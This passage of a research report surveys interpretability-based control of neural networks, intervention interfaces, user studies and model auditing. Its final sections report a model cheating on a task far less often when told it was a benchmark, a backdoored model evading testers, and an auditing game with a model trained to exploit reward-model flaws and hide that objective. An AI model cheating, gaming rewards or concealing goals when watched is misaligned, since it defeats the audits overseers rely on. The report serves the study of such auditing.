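In one example, the network misclassifies a picture of a grizzly bear as an otter. The probe gives "fierce" a value of 0.08 and "timid" a value of 0.91. After the user corrects these and two other concepts, the network classifies the picture as a grizzly bear.

The edit can fail if the later layers don't use the information the probe has found. Bhalla and colleagues met the same gap between what a probe detects and what affects the output when they steered language models with probes. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the later layers to give the right label from the edited states. They minimise the average of L(g(z′), y), where g now stands for those layers, and keep the earlier layers and the probe fixed. On artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect with only 50 labelled examples for the probe and the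 fine-tuning.

The paper's most realistic test used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from radiologists' reports. The scores below give the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with an abnormal finding above a random one without.

| Model | Score without corrections | Effect of corrections |
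|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.789 | No benefit |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.765 | Less benefit than in the fine-tuned network |
| Ordinary network, converted into a bottleneck model after training | 0.801 | Slight benefit, none, or harm |
| Ordinary network, fine-tuned for corrections | 0.808 | Clear benefit |

The extra training data alone probably don't explain the last result, because a network fine-tuned on the same data only to recognise the concepts scored 0.785. The result is good evidence that access to a network's internals is not enough to control it. Laguna and colleagues could read and edit the ordinary network as freely as the fine-tuned one, but their corrections did not improve the ordinary network's answers.

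However, the task was an easy test, because a radiologist who tells the model that she sees a fracture has already answered the question of whether there is a finding. Predicting something she can't see, such as how the patient will fare, would be a better test. The experiment also involved no radiologists, so it doesn't show what happens when the corrections are wrong.

On photographs of animals, correcting the concepts the network was least certain about improved its answers faster than correcting random ones. A system could therefore prompt a busy doctor to check the least certain concepts first.

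### Incomplete lists and leakage

A bottleneck model can use only the information its list of concepts can express. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting loss of accuracy as a common weakness of the design. Laguna and colleagues created artificial data in which the concepts only partly determined the label, and ordinary networks did better on it than the bottleneck model.

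Training can also encode the missing information in the concept values, which researchers call leakage. The invented hospital model has no concept for gender, but after training it might give "stethoscope" a value of 0.9 for men who wear one and 0.6 for women who do. A user would read the 0.6 as uncertainty, while the second part of the model uses it as a signal of gender and lowers the lead of "doctor" by 0.3. The model would then have the same bias as in the CLIP case, even though its list of concepts suggests that gender plays no role.

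*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a check for whether the second part of a model relies on something other than the concepts' stated meaning, a problem called leakage. The researcher trains a separate version of the second part on the correct concepts, then compares its accuracy with that of the original model after correcting every concept. If the separate version reaches 90%, for example, and the original only 80%, the original has leakage. The check misses some cases, because a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. Passing on only 0 or 1 for each concept leaves less room for hidden signals, but also discards the model's uncertainty.

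Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats it as damaging to both understanding and intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that some models designed with room for extra information respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage, but only if a correction leaves the extra information intact and the information about each concept stays separate.

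The answer probably depends on the user's purpose. A doctor who wants the best diagnosis for one patient benefits from any extra information the model has. But a list that omits gender will mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses it.

### A language model built from named concepts

A language model needs a very long list of concepts. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a model with 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the company built it. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and trained another model to label the whole training text with those concepts.

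Steerling's ordinary layers compute a state h for each token. A concept module then splits this state into three parts, h = k + u + ε:

- k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is.
- u is the same sum for about 101,000 further concepts, which the model learned without being given names for them.
- ε, the residual, is whatever remains.

The final step, from the state to a score for each possible token, uses only multiplication and addition, so each score is the exact sum of the contributions of all concepts and the residual. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all his savings into one stock. The largest contributions listed for a passage of the answer come from "Risk and Danger" (0.017) and "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011).

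Guide Labs reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, and took this as a sign that predictions pass through them. But the figure includes the unnamed concepts and ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. For example, if the named concepts raise a token's score by 10, the unnamed ones lower it by 10, and the residual raises it by 1, the formula gives 20 ÷ 21 = 95%, even though the concepts' contributions cancel out and the net change comes from the residual.

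The residual also weakens the design. It contains everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original state, and only training pressure keeps information in the concepts. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so the company kept the residual. Removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests.

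*Steerling-8B: The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model*, a forum post with the same title as Guide Labs's announcement, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect. This objection is too strong for the final step, where deleting a concept's contribution changes each score by exactly that amount. It has more force for the rest of the model, because the concept module makes up only 4% of the parameters and the layers that set how active each concept is are as hard to interpret as any others. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

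The names also do not always fit. When the company showed people lists of words typical of 100 concepts, they recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. When people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a five-point scale, the company's names scored 3.98 and names written by other participants scored 3.50. The concepts are also mostly topics. They can show that a passage concerns risk, but they were not designed to show whether the model is, for instance, telling users what they want to hear.

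Guide Labs had expected people to be able to steer such a model through its concepts. After the main training, this steering worked poorly, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The main training had not included such edits. During a further round of training, the company used four short phases to train the model to respond to them. A second model graded the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

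| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, before the further training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before the further training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

As with the chest X-rays, people could read the concepts before they could reliably use them to control the model, and training for intervention narrowed the gap. Even with that training, steering only about matched what a prompt had achieved with the earlier version, and the text was clearly worse.

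When the researchers subtracted a concept about publishing to suppress it, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because these words lay in the opposite direction. To avoid this side effect, the researchers now lower only the scores of words that the concept favours.

It is hard to determine how much this design reduces accuracy. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs used less computing than the makers of those models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. The company also trained pairs of small models with and without a concept module, and concluded that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computing as the largest of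 these runs, so applying the conclusion to large models requires extrapolation.

*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) presents a two-stage method in which a developer finds the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for explosives, and suppresses them while the model runs. Guide Labs says in the announcement that this method can replace thousands of safety training examples. The steering scores above don't test that claim because they come from random concepts. Outsiders can examine the published weights, but they can't easily repeat the comparisons between designs because Guide Labs did not release the training code.

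### Fewer connections, and tools for use during training

Designers can also make a network easier to follow without naming any concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task. In the sparse models, this part was roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. Removing it severely impaired performance on the task, which showed that the network depended on it.

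A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one by one, which was not true of ordinary models. This comes closer to a circuit diagram than anything in Steerling. But the models are small, and forcing weights to zero makes them less capable. Scattered zeros also save little time on common AI chips, which are built to multiply full tables of numbers. Gao and colleagues have tried to bring this interpretability to ordinary models by training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' states.

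Goodfire's product Silico, released in April 2026, lets developers inspect a model during training and adjust the training accordingly. Goodfire advertises "health checks" that find faults in a model's internals early, and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, but its product page includes no measurements. In this report's terms, Silico is mainly a tool for reconfiguration, because the changes end up in the weights.

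Goodfire published its best-known figure before it released the product. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced $150 million of new investment, the company said it had halved a language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements, by using signals from inside the model during training. The forum post's worry about Steerling applies more strongly here, because a model trained against a reading of its internals may learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour. To rule this out, a developer would have to check the answers by some independent method.

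In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 reported that Goodfire had used its tools to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes that kept the model's other gains. Ai2 supplied the models, so it is not a neutral judge, but others can check such work because Ai2 publishes its training data along with its models.

### Whether ordinary networks are readable enough

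If people can read ordinary networks well enough, they may not need special designs. Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 suggest that ordinary improvements to a network's architecture may be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons in ordinary language models detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

AI systems may also read the internals of other models. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network. Without using any tools, Astra correctly identified the game the network had learned to play, Breakout. They also asked it to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra found a flaw in the weights that trapped the model in reasoning loops, and corrected it by changing about one weight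 in 6,000. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score for following instructions tripled.

Nobody had designed Qwen for this kind of repair, so the result weakens the case for using special designs to find and fix faults. It is less relevant to correcting single cases. Astra made a lasting change to the weights, which people could judge by the new test scores. By contrast, a radiologist who wants to correct a network that has missed a fracture in one patient's X-ray needs a control labelled "fracture" and later layers that respond to it.

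## What an intervention interface needs, and how people use one

A radiologist who wants to correct an AI system's reading of one X-ray has to find the control labelled "fracture" in time, see what it changes and be sure that it won't affect the next patient. Schmidt and Herrmann proposed six principles for interfaces that make this possible. They started from the "golden rules" that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wrote for ordinary software, such as offering feedback and making actions easy to reverse, and asked how each rule changes when a system mostly runs by itself. Herrmann later added requirements that matter in workplaces, such as keeping a record of interventions.

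### Eight requirements

Merged, the two lists come to eight requirements, each of which prevents a different failure.

- Visible options. People who don't know that they can intervene put up with the automatic behaviour or work around it. Someone may wave her arms at a motion-sensor light every few minutes because nothing near it shows how to keep it on.
- Preview. Without one, a person discovers a mistake only after it has had consequences. A simulation could show a warehouse clerk which orders a new rule would hold back before she applies it.
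- Quick start. A control hidden three menus deep is useless while children are walking towards a parking car. Herrmann wants controls to be as easy to reach as an emergency stop, and Schmidt and Herrmann suggest shortcuts that combine several steps.
- A clear beginning and end. Suppose someone in an autonomous car presses the accelerator and then lifts her foot. She may want the car to slow down, or she may want to hand control of the speed back to it. Unless the interface settles this, the car may do the opposite of what she expects.
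- Automatic expiry. This protects people who forget to switch a system back on, like the truck drivers with their brake assistants. Herrmann would also allow a system to end an intervention early if it is leading to danger.
- Undo. People who can't reverse a change are reluctant to explore. Schmidt and Herrmann point out that taking back an action is often impossible, so the interface may have to reverse its effect instead. A clerk can't unsend an order, for example, but she can cancel it.
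- A record with reasons. Without one, nobody can judge later whether an intervention was right or whether a repeated one calls for a lasting change. The entry "threshold raised to 7%" is of little use if nobody knows whether the operator distrusted the sensor or was running a trial.
- A display of who is in control. If a driver believes the car is braking and the car has left the braking to her, nobody brakes. Other people may need this information too. When a resident overrides the alarm in a smart home, Herrmann wants the security service to be able to verify that it was the resident.

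Some of these requirements conflict. A preview delays the intervention, so it is better suited to adding a warehouse rule than to intervening when a car is about to crash.

Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical studies have derived such requirements, and that the lack of complete intervention interfaces makes it hard to test whether the idea works. The list is therefore based on reasoning. Forgotten brake assistants are a good argument for automatic expiry, but nobody has measured how much harm a missing preview or an incomplete record does.

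A good interface may also go unused. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to ignore a maintenance warning only if their organisation backs them. Someone has to decide who may intervene and under what conditions, and supervisors have to recognise an intervention as part of the job even when it was only a test.

### Informing people without taking up their attention

Most of the eight requirements involve giving people information. This conflicts with another of Schmidt and Herrmann's principles, which is to demand as little attention as possible. They call the conflict the feedback dilemma. Automation saves effort only if people can ignore it most of the time, but they can intervene only if they notice that something is wrong.

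Suppose warehouse software makes 400 ordering decisions a day, and an experienced clerk would change four of them. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the software shows her only the 40 decisions it is least certain about, she needs 20 minutes. But if two of the four bad orders are among the other 360, she won't see them, because the software was confident about them.

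Schmidt and Herrmann propose giving little feedback during normal operation and detailed feedback during an intervention. This works for a driver who has already taken over the steering, but it helps the clerk less because her difficulty is knowing when to intervene. Herrmann would make further information easy to retrieve, so the clerk could look up any order that seemed odd. She could also check 20 of the other 360 orders at random each day. On average she would find one of the confident mistakes every nine days, which is slow but enough to show that they exist.

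### What the software has to supply

An interface can only offer what the software behind it can store and compute. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture for systems that let people explore explanations of a model. The software has to recompute results quickly so that users can try what-if changes, and save earlier states so that they can return to them. It also has to record which model version, data and settings produced a result, so that an auditor can reconstruct it.

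*X-SYS* cites research showing that software must respond within about a second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought. Some methods for explaining a model take far longer. The paper addresses this by preparing the slow parts, such as the example images for each component, in advance and computing only the response to the user's action live.

Saved interventions can also have effects that users don't expect. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for Rhino-Cyt, a system that sorts nasal cells into nine types to help doctors diagnose allergies and inflammation. A doctor who disagrees with the system can change the cell type, rewrite the system's explanation, or both. The software logs these changes and uses them to retrain the model, so a correction for one patient can affect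 the results for later patients. This makes the correction a reconfiguration as well as an intervention.

Rewriting an explanation is also an uncertain way to change a model's reasoning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit rules, so an explanation can correspond directly to a rule, which the software can then update. With a neural network, the doctor's edit becomes additional training data, and the network may learn something other than what the doctor intended. Esposito and colleagues had not yet tested the interface with users, and they list its effects on accuracy and mental effort as questions for later work.

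### Debugging CLIP with SemanticLens

Component 3177, the "woman" component in CLIP, comes from a web tool called SemanticLens. Labarta and colleagues designed it to take users through four steps:

1. Predict. The user chooses an image, and the tool shows the model's label and its confidence.
2. Review. The tool ranks components by their contribution to the label, which it estimates by multiplying each component's activation by a gradient. The user can read a short description of each component and look at images that activate it strongly.
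3. Hypothesise. The user forms an idea of what went wrong, for example that "woman" is pushing the label towards "nurse".
4. Test. The user moves a slider that rescales the component's activation, anywhere from zero to double its value, and runs the image again. The tool then shows how the label and confidence have changed.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried the tool, and only one of them had used activation steering before. In sessions of about 40 minutes, they thought aloud while working on two faults in CLIP. In the first task, words written across a picture misled the model. In the second, CLIP gave women lower-status job labels than men. Each task had two cases, and the tool showed the correct label throughout.

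Participants began each task without the sliders, so they could see the ranked components and their descriptions but couldn't change anything. The researchers switched the sliders on once participants had begun to form hypotheses or had stopped making progress.

| | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
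| Corrected the label | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

More people corrected the labels than understood the faults. One participant fixed the misleading-text case on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or finding the component. Another also failed to find the component but strengthened components for bananas and cities until CLIP gave the labels "Banana" and "Berlin". The tool showed the correct answer, so participants could push the model towards it without diagnosing the problem.

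Seven of the eight participants suppressed suspicious components, and only two strengthened components for the correct label. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the tool encouraged this by first listing the components that contributed most to the wrong label. A list of components that supported the correct label might have led to different experiments.

Participants justified their trust differently after they were given the sliders. Before they could intervene, two expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. This is a better basis, although the model's responses to a few images are weak evidence of how it would respond to thousands of others. Three participants made their trust conditional on further checks, and one of them asked for results on a full test set.

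Only one participant understood what the slider did. Most of the others thought they were changing the model's weights, so the tool had not met the requirement to make clear when an intervention ends. Half of the participants also found the component descriptions confusing, but seven valued the example images.

Two participants said that making several changes at once makes it hard to tell which one had the effect. Another asked for a score showing how a local correction would affect the model as a whole. Such a score would be a preview in Herrmann's sense and would warn users about side effects on other images.

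The study has two confounds. The sliders always came after the phase without them, so participants may have reasoned better because they had spent longer on the case. The gender task always came after the text task, so practice could explain the drop from 2.1 to 1.5 attempts. Most participants also found the gender task easier. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge this. A comparison group that kept working without sliders for the same length of time would have separated the effect of steering from that of practice.

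The study also has a ceiling effect. All eight participants corrected both faults, so the success rate can't show whether the tool is better than another method. The faults were easy to guess from the pictures, and one participant asked for a case they couldn't solve on their own. With eight people, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 63% among similar experts. The study shows that experts can learn to use such a tool within a single session, but not that they find hidden faults with it.

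*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for language models. A user searches for a concept, inspects the features that seem to match it, and checks the match by seeing how those features affect the model's behaviour. Labarta and colleagues note that the *ConceptViz* study, with 12 participants, focused on usability and did not examine how steering affected people's trust or their ideas of how the model works.

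### Sliders for writing

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gave people sliders for revising texts. The tool, also called DimSteer, has a language model write 30 versions of the requested text, averages the activations for each version, and calculates the directions in which the versions differ most. A second model names up to three of these directions, such as "Formality" or "Urgency", and each becomes a slider that steers the first model in that direction.

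DimSteer meets several of the eight requirements. It shows sample texts for both ends of each slider, highlights what has changed since the first draft, and has a reset button. Users who want a quality that has no slider can type it in, and the tool calculates a direction for it from contrasting texts.

Sixteen people revised the same five texts with sliders and with written prompts. Half began with the sliders and half with the prompts, so practice can't easily explain the difference between the two methods. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

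| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Success, as rated by the participants | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per text | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The sliders also gave people ideas. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for these changes in a prompt. One wanted a more uncomfortable description of a storm and liked a slider called "Dissonance", a quality they had not known how to describe.

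Fourteen participants thought the sliders took less effort, but there is no evidence that the sliders led to better texts. Participants judged their own success, and the researchers reported no independent ratings. Only 11 preferred the sliders overall, a majority that could easily be due to chance. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5, which was not reliably above neutral.

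It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from access to the model's activations. Sliders might save as much effort if they just added "more formal" to a hidden prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their comparison can't separate automatically discovered sliders from ones a designer or language model might suggest. They would need a third group whose sliders worked through prompts.

Generating a text after each slider change took 15 seconds on average, far longer than the one-second target in *X-SYS*, but participants reported little frustration. A writer can probably tolerate this delay more easily than an engineer who wants to test ten components in quick succession.

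Readers may not notice the change a slider is meant to make. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated texts from a language model that the researchers had steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, but the participants did not operate any controls. According to Labarta and colleagues' summary, steering made the intended emotions more noticeable, but beyond a certain strength the texts became steadily less coherent.

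These effects varied in size. Diallo and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. Steering strength explained 49% of the variation in how comprehensible people found the texts. The combination of intended emotion and strength explained about 10% of the variation in perceived sadness and only 1% of the variation in perceived surprise. Someone using a slider for surprise might therefore make a text harder to read without making it noticeably more surprising, so the interface would need to show where the usable range ends.

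### A dashboard for a chatbot's model of its user

Chatbots can adapt their answers to what they infer about a user, usually without showing her the inference. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an interface that displays these inferences. While a user chats with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older open-weight model, a panel shows her age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as inferred from the model's activations. She can pin any of these to a different value and have the chatbot answer again.

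TalkTuner does this with probes. To read an attribute, the software adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and applies a reading probe to the activations at its end. To change the attribute, it steers the model along the direction of a separate control probe, trained on activations at the end of the user's message. Chen and colleagues tested the steering with 30 questions per attribute, and had GPT-4 judge whether the model's answers matched the value they had set. Steering with the control probes succeeded in 93–100% of cases, compared with 80–93% for the reading probes, although the reading probes were slightly better at detecting the attributes. Bhalla and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting and steering.

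Nineteen people then used the chatbot to choose clothes for a party, plan a trip and design an exercise routine. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the display, and one with the display and the controls. After six turns of conversation, the model's inferences about users' age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

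Nearly half of the participants found answers they considered biased. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people received more detailed answers after changing their gender to male. Chen and colleagues had not anticipated some of these biases, which suggests that ordinary users can help with testing if they have the right controls.

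These discoveries are leads that need further testing. Pinning an attribute may push the model further than a real conversation would, and an answer can also change by chance when the same question is asked again. One case is stronger because it involved no intervention. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had not mentioned his gender, and the display showed that it had classified him as female.

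The dashboard raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's inferences about them were accurate. Some trusted it less after seeing it use stereotypes, and one woman was sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile. Participants were more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chat window, but five felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a low-income user might dislike having to set her own status to "low".

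A pinned value stays in place until the user releases it. The panel marks it as pinned, which makes it harder to forget. Pinning suits a user who wants to correct a wrong gender for the whole conversation, but a setting that expires after one answer would better suit someone curious about the answers other people get. As with Herrmann's coffee machine, the interface should offer both. The participants were mostly students and researchers, so the study provides little evidence of how people with less education would react to seeing their own profile.

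### Where more control did not help

Giving users more control can increase their work without improving their understanding. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, studied explanations that describe the smallest input change that would reverse a model's decision. For a rejected loan, this might be an income 200 euros higher. They asked 64 students of technical subjects to work out how a classifier made its decisions from five inputs labelled A to E, of which only A, B and C affected the result.

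Participants could request as many sets of explanations as they liked during a 30-minute session. One group always received explanations calculated with the same settings. For a second group, the software varied the settings at random. The third group had sliders to choose which inputs the explanations should change or leave alone.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
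| Cases opened plus sets of explanations requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Understanding, self-rated (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with sliders explored twice as much as people with fixed settings but didn't understand the classifier any better, and they were the most frustrated of the three groups. They excluded inputs from the explanations more than twice as often as the random settings did, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task. The researchers suggest that controls should come with sensible defaults and short hints about what each adjustment can reveal.

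The group with fixed settings rated its understanding of the classifier highest, but its test scores were practically the same as the other groups'. Researchers who relied on self-ratings would have concluded that giving people control over the settings harms their understanding.

The evidence that having one's own sliders didn't help is fairly convincing for this task. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 1.2 points out of 10 to a gain of about 0.6. But the classifier was simple and most people did well, which left little room for improvement. The sliders also let people change only the explanations, not the classifier's internal steps, so the result applies only indirectly to tools like SemanticLens.

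Earlier studies had mixed results. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations improved tested understanding but took people longer. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that some gains of this kind came from extra information in the interactive versions, so they designed their own study to give every group equivalent information. If people using an intervention interface learn from seeing what happens when component 3177 is zero, a prepared display of that result might teach them as much as a slider. The slider would still be useful for questions the designer had not anticipated.

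*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports that control improved performance. In the study, 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers tried to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. Half of them chose which patient data the model should use and set upper and lower limits for each value. The other half reviewed automatic corrections to the data and decided which to accept. Each person had ten minutes and could retrain the model several times.

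In the manual group, 84% of participants ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% in the automated group. Individual changes improved the model 71% of the time in the manual group and 51% of the time in the automated group. The manual group needed significantly more clicks. It may also have benefited from trying several versions and watching the score, which can produce a model that fits the available test cases better than it fits future patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn of this risk, known as overfitting.

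Participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' study carried out reconfigurations. Some worried about having too much control over medical data, and some grew sceptical when their changes made the model worse. The researchers recommend saving earlier versions so that people can restore them, and having colleagues approve changes. These are the same safeguards as Herrmann's undo and record, but they matter more here because the change does not expire.

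### Understanding, trust and performance

The evidence that control improves understanding is weak. The engineers who used SemanticLens moved from noticing correlations to testing causes, but the study had no comparison group. In the diabetes study, tested understanding rose significantly in the manual group and not in the automated group, but the difference between the two groups' gains was small enough to be due to chance. TalkTuner did teach people that the chatbot had an internal model of them and used it, which they hadn't known, but they could learn much of this from the display alone, before they touched any controls.

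People should trust a system less after finding a fault in it, so more trust is not always an improvement. People responded reasonably to TalkTuner and SemanticLens in this respect, because they took into account what they had observed. In the diabetes study, trust was similar in both groups even though the manual group produced better models. None of these studies tested whether people relied on the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which is what matters when a doctor has to decide whether to override it.

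The gain in the diabetes study came from lasting changes to training data. No comparable result yet exists for temporary changes to a network's activations. DimSteer saved time and effort, but participants felt equally successful with prompts. The SemanticLens study didn't compare it with another method. The studies therefore support giving such controls to experts looking for faults and to users who want to adjust a style, but they don't show that a clerk or a doctor would make better decisions with them.

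A more decisive experiment would randomly assign people to three versions of the same system. One group could only change inputs and reject outputs, another could also see the internal components, and the last could change those components as well. The model would have to be right in many cases, so that needless interventions could do harm. The researchers would measure correct decisions, the time people took, and new errors in other cases. To reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 80% correct decisions, they would need about 290 independent decisions in each group, and more if each person made several.

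## What access to internals adds to testing

Researchers can plant a fault in a model, give the model to people who don't know what the fault is, and count how many of them find it. Experiments like this measure the value of internal access more directly than user studies do, because the researchers already know what the fault is. In some experiments, auditors who could read or change activations found far more faults, but in others, auditors did best by asking the model cleverer questions.

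### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that purely black-box audits are inadequate because a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for faults that appear only in rare circumstances. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, and a tester who doesn't know the signal is unlikely to send it.

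A model that passes every test may still fail many times in use. If it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence), or up to 1,000 failures a day in a million daily conversations. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real conversations, and testers who write their own prompts can't be sure they do.

The developer may also know the tests in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could then change the model's answers to those tests without fixing the flaw. They add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

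When a black-box test reveals a fault, the tester learns little about the cause. She can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but its explanation often doesn't match how it reached that answer. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may not fix the underlying problem.

With access to weights and activations, testers can also use these methods:

- *Stronger attacks.* Gradients show how to change an input so that the model is more likely to fail, which is much faster than trial and error. Testers can also alter the activations themselves. This can expose a failure even if they haven't found an input that triggers it.
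- *Reading what the model represents.* A tester can check whether the model has picked up a piece of information at all, whatever it says in its answers.
- *Fine-tuning.* Training on a few harmful examples can bring back abilities that the developer had taught the model not to show. If they return that easily, the developer had not removed them.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the second method with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to users' politics. With black-box access, she can only look for signs of this in the model's answers. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, she would have strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers in this way.

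Auditors will probably rarely get such a clear result. TalkTuner could read users' age, gender and education from the activations of an older open model, so a modern one very likely represents their politics too. The auditor would have to intervene to find out whether the model uses this information. If her classifier failed to find it, a better one might still succeed.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results as well, partly so they can choose tests the developer has not run. To prevent leaks, auditors could run their tests on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

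### Why auditors still need black-box tests

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component of the model, but she still needs to test how the model behaves.

Their main argument is that an auditor needs the finished model to establish how it behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on the training method and the random starting weights. An auditor who finds biased training data therefore has reason to suspect that the finished model is biased, but can't be sure. She can confirm it by sending the model job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and finding that it favors the men.

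Black-box tests also have practical advantages. The same test works on models with different designs, the auditor needs less technical skill, and the company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

The two positions are closer than they look. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests miss some problems and often need support from other evidence. For example, Facebook's ranking algorithm once gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally spread emotional posts. An auditor who had seen this rule might have questioned it earlier. Casper and colleagues don't suggest dropping black-box tests. The two sides mainly disagree about how often auditors need more than these tests. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't tailor a standard procedure to every system.

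One of their arguments now looks weak because it assumes that a model can't recognise an audit. They write that people in an audit of a company's hiring can misreport their preferences, whereas the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a built-in opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one line in one environment. But a drop this large means that a black-box audit may measure how a model behaves when it recognises a test, rather than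 how it behaves in practice.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even where those scores are mistaken. The researchers taught the model this objective with invented documents about the flaws of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model then put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

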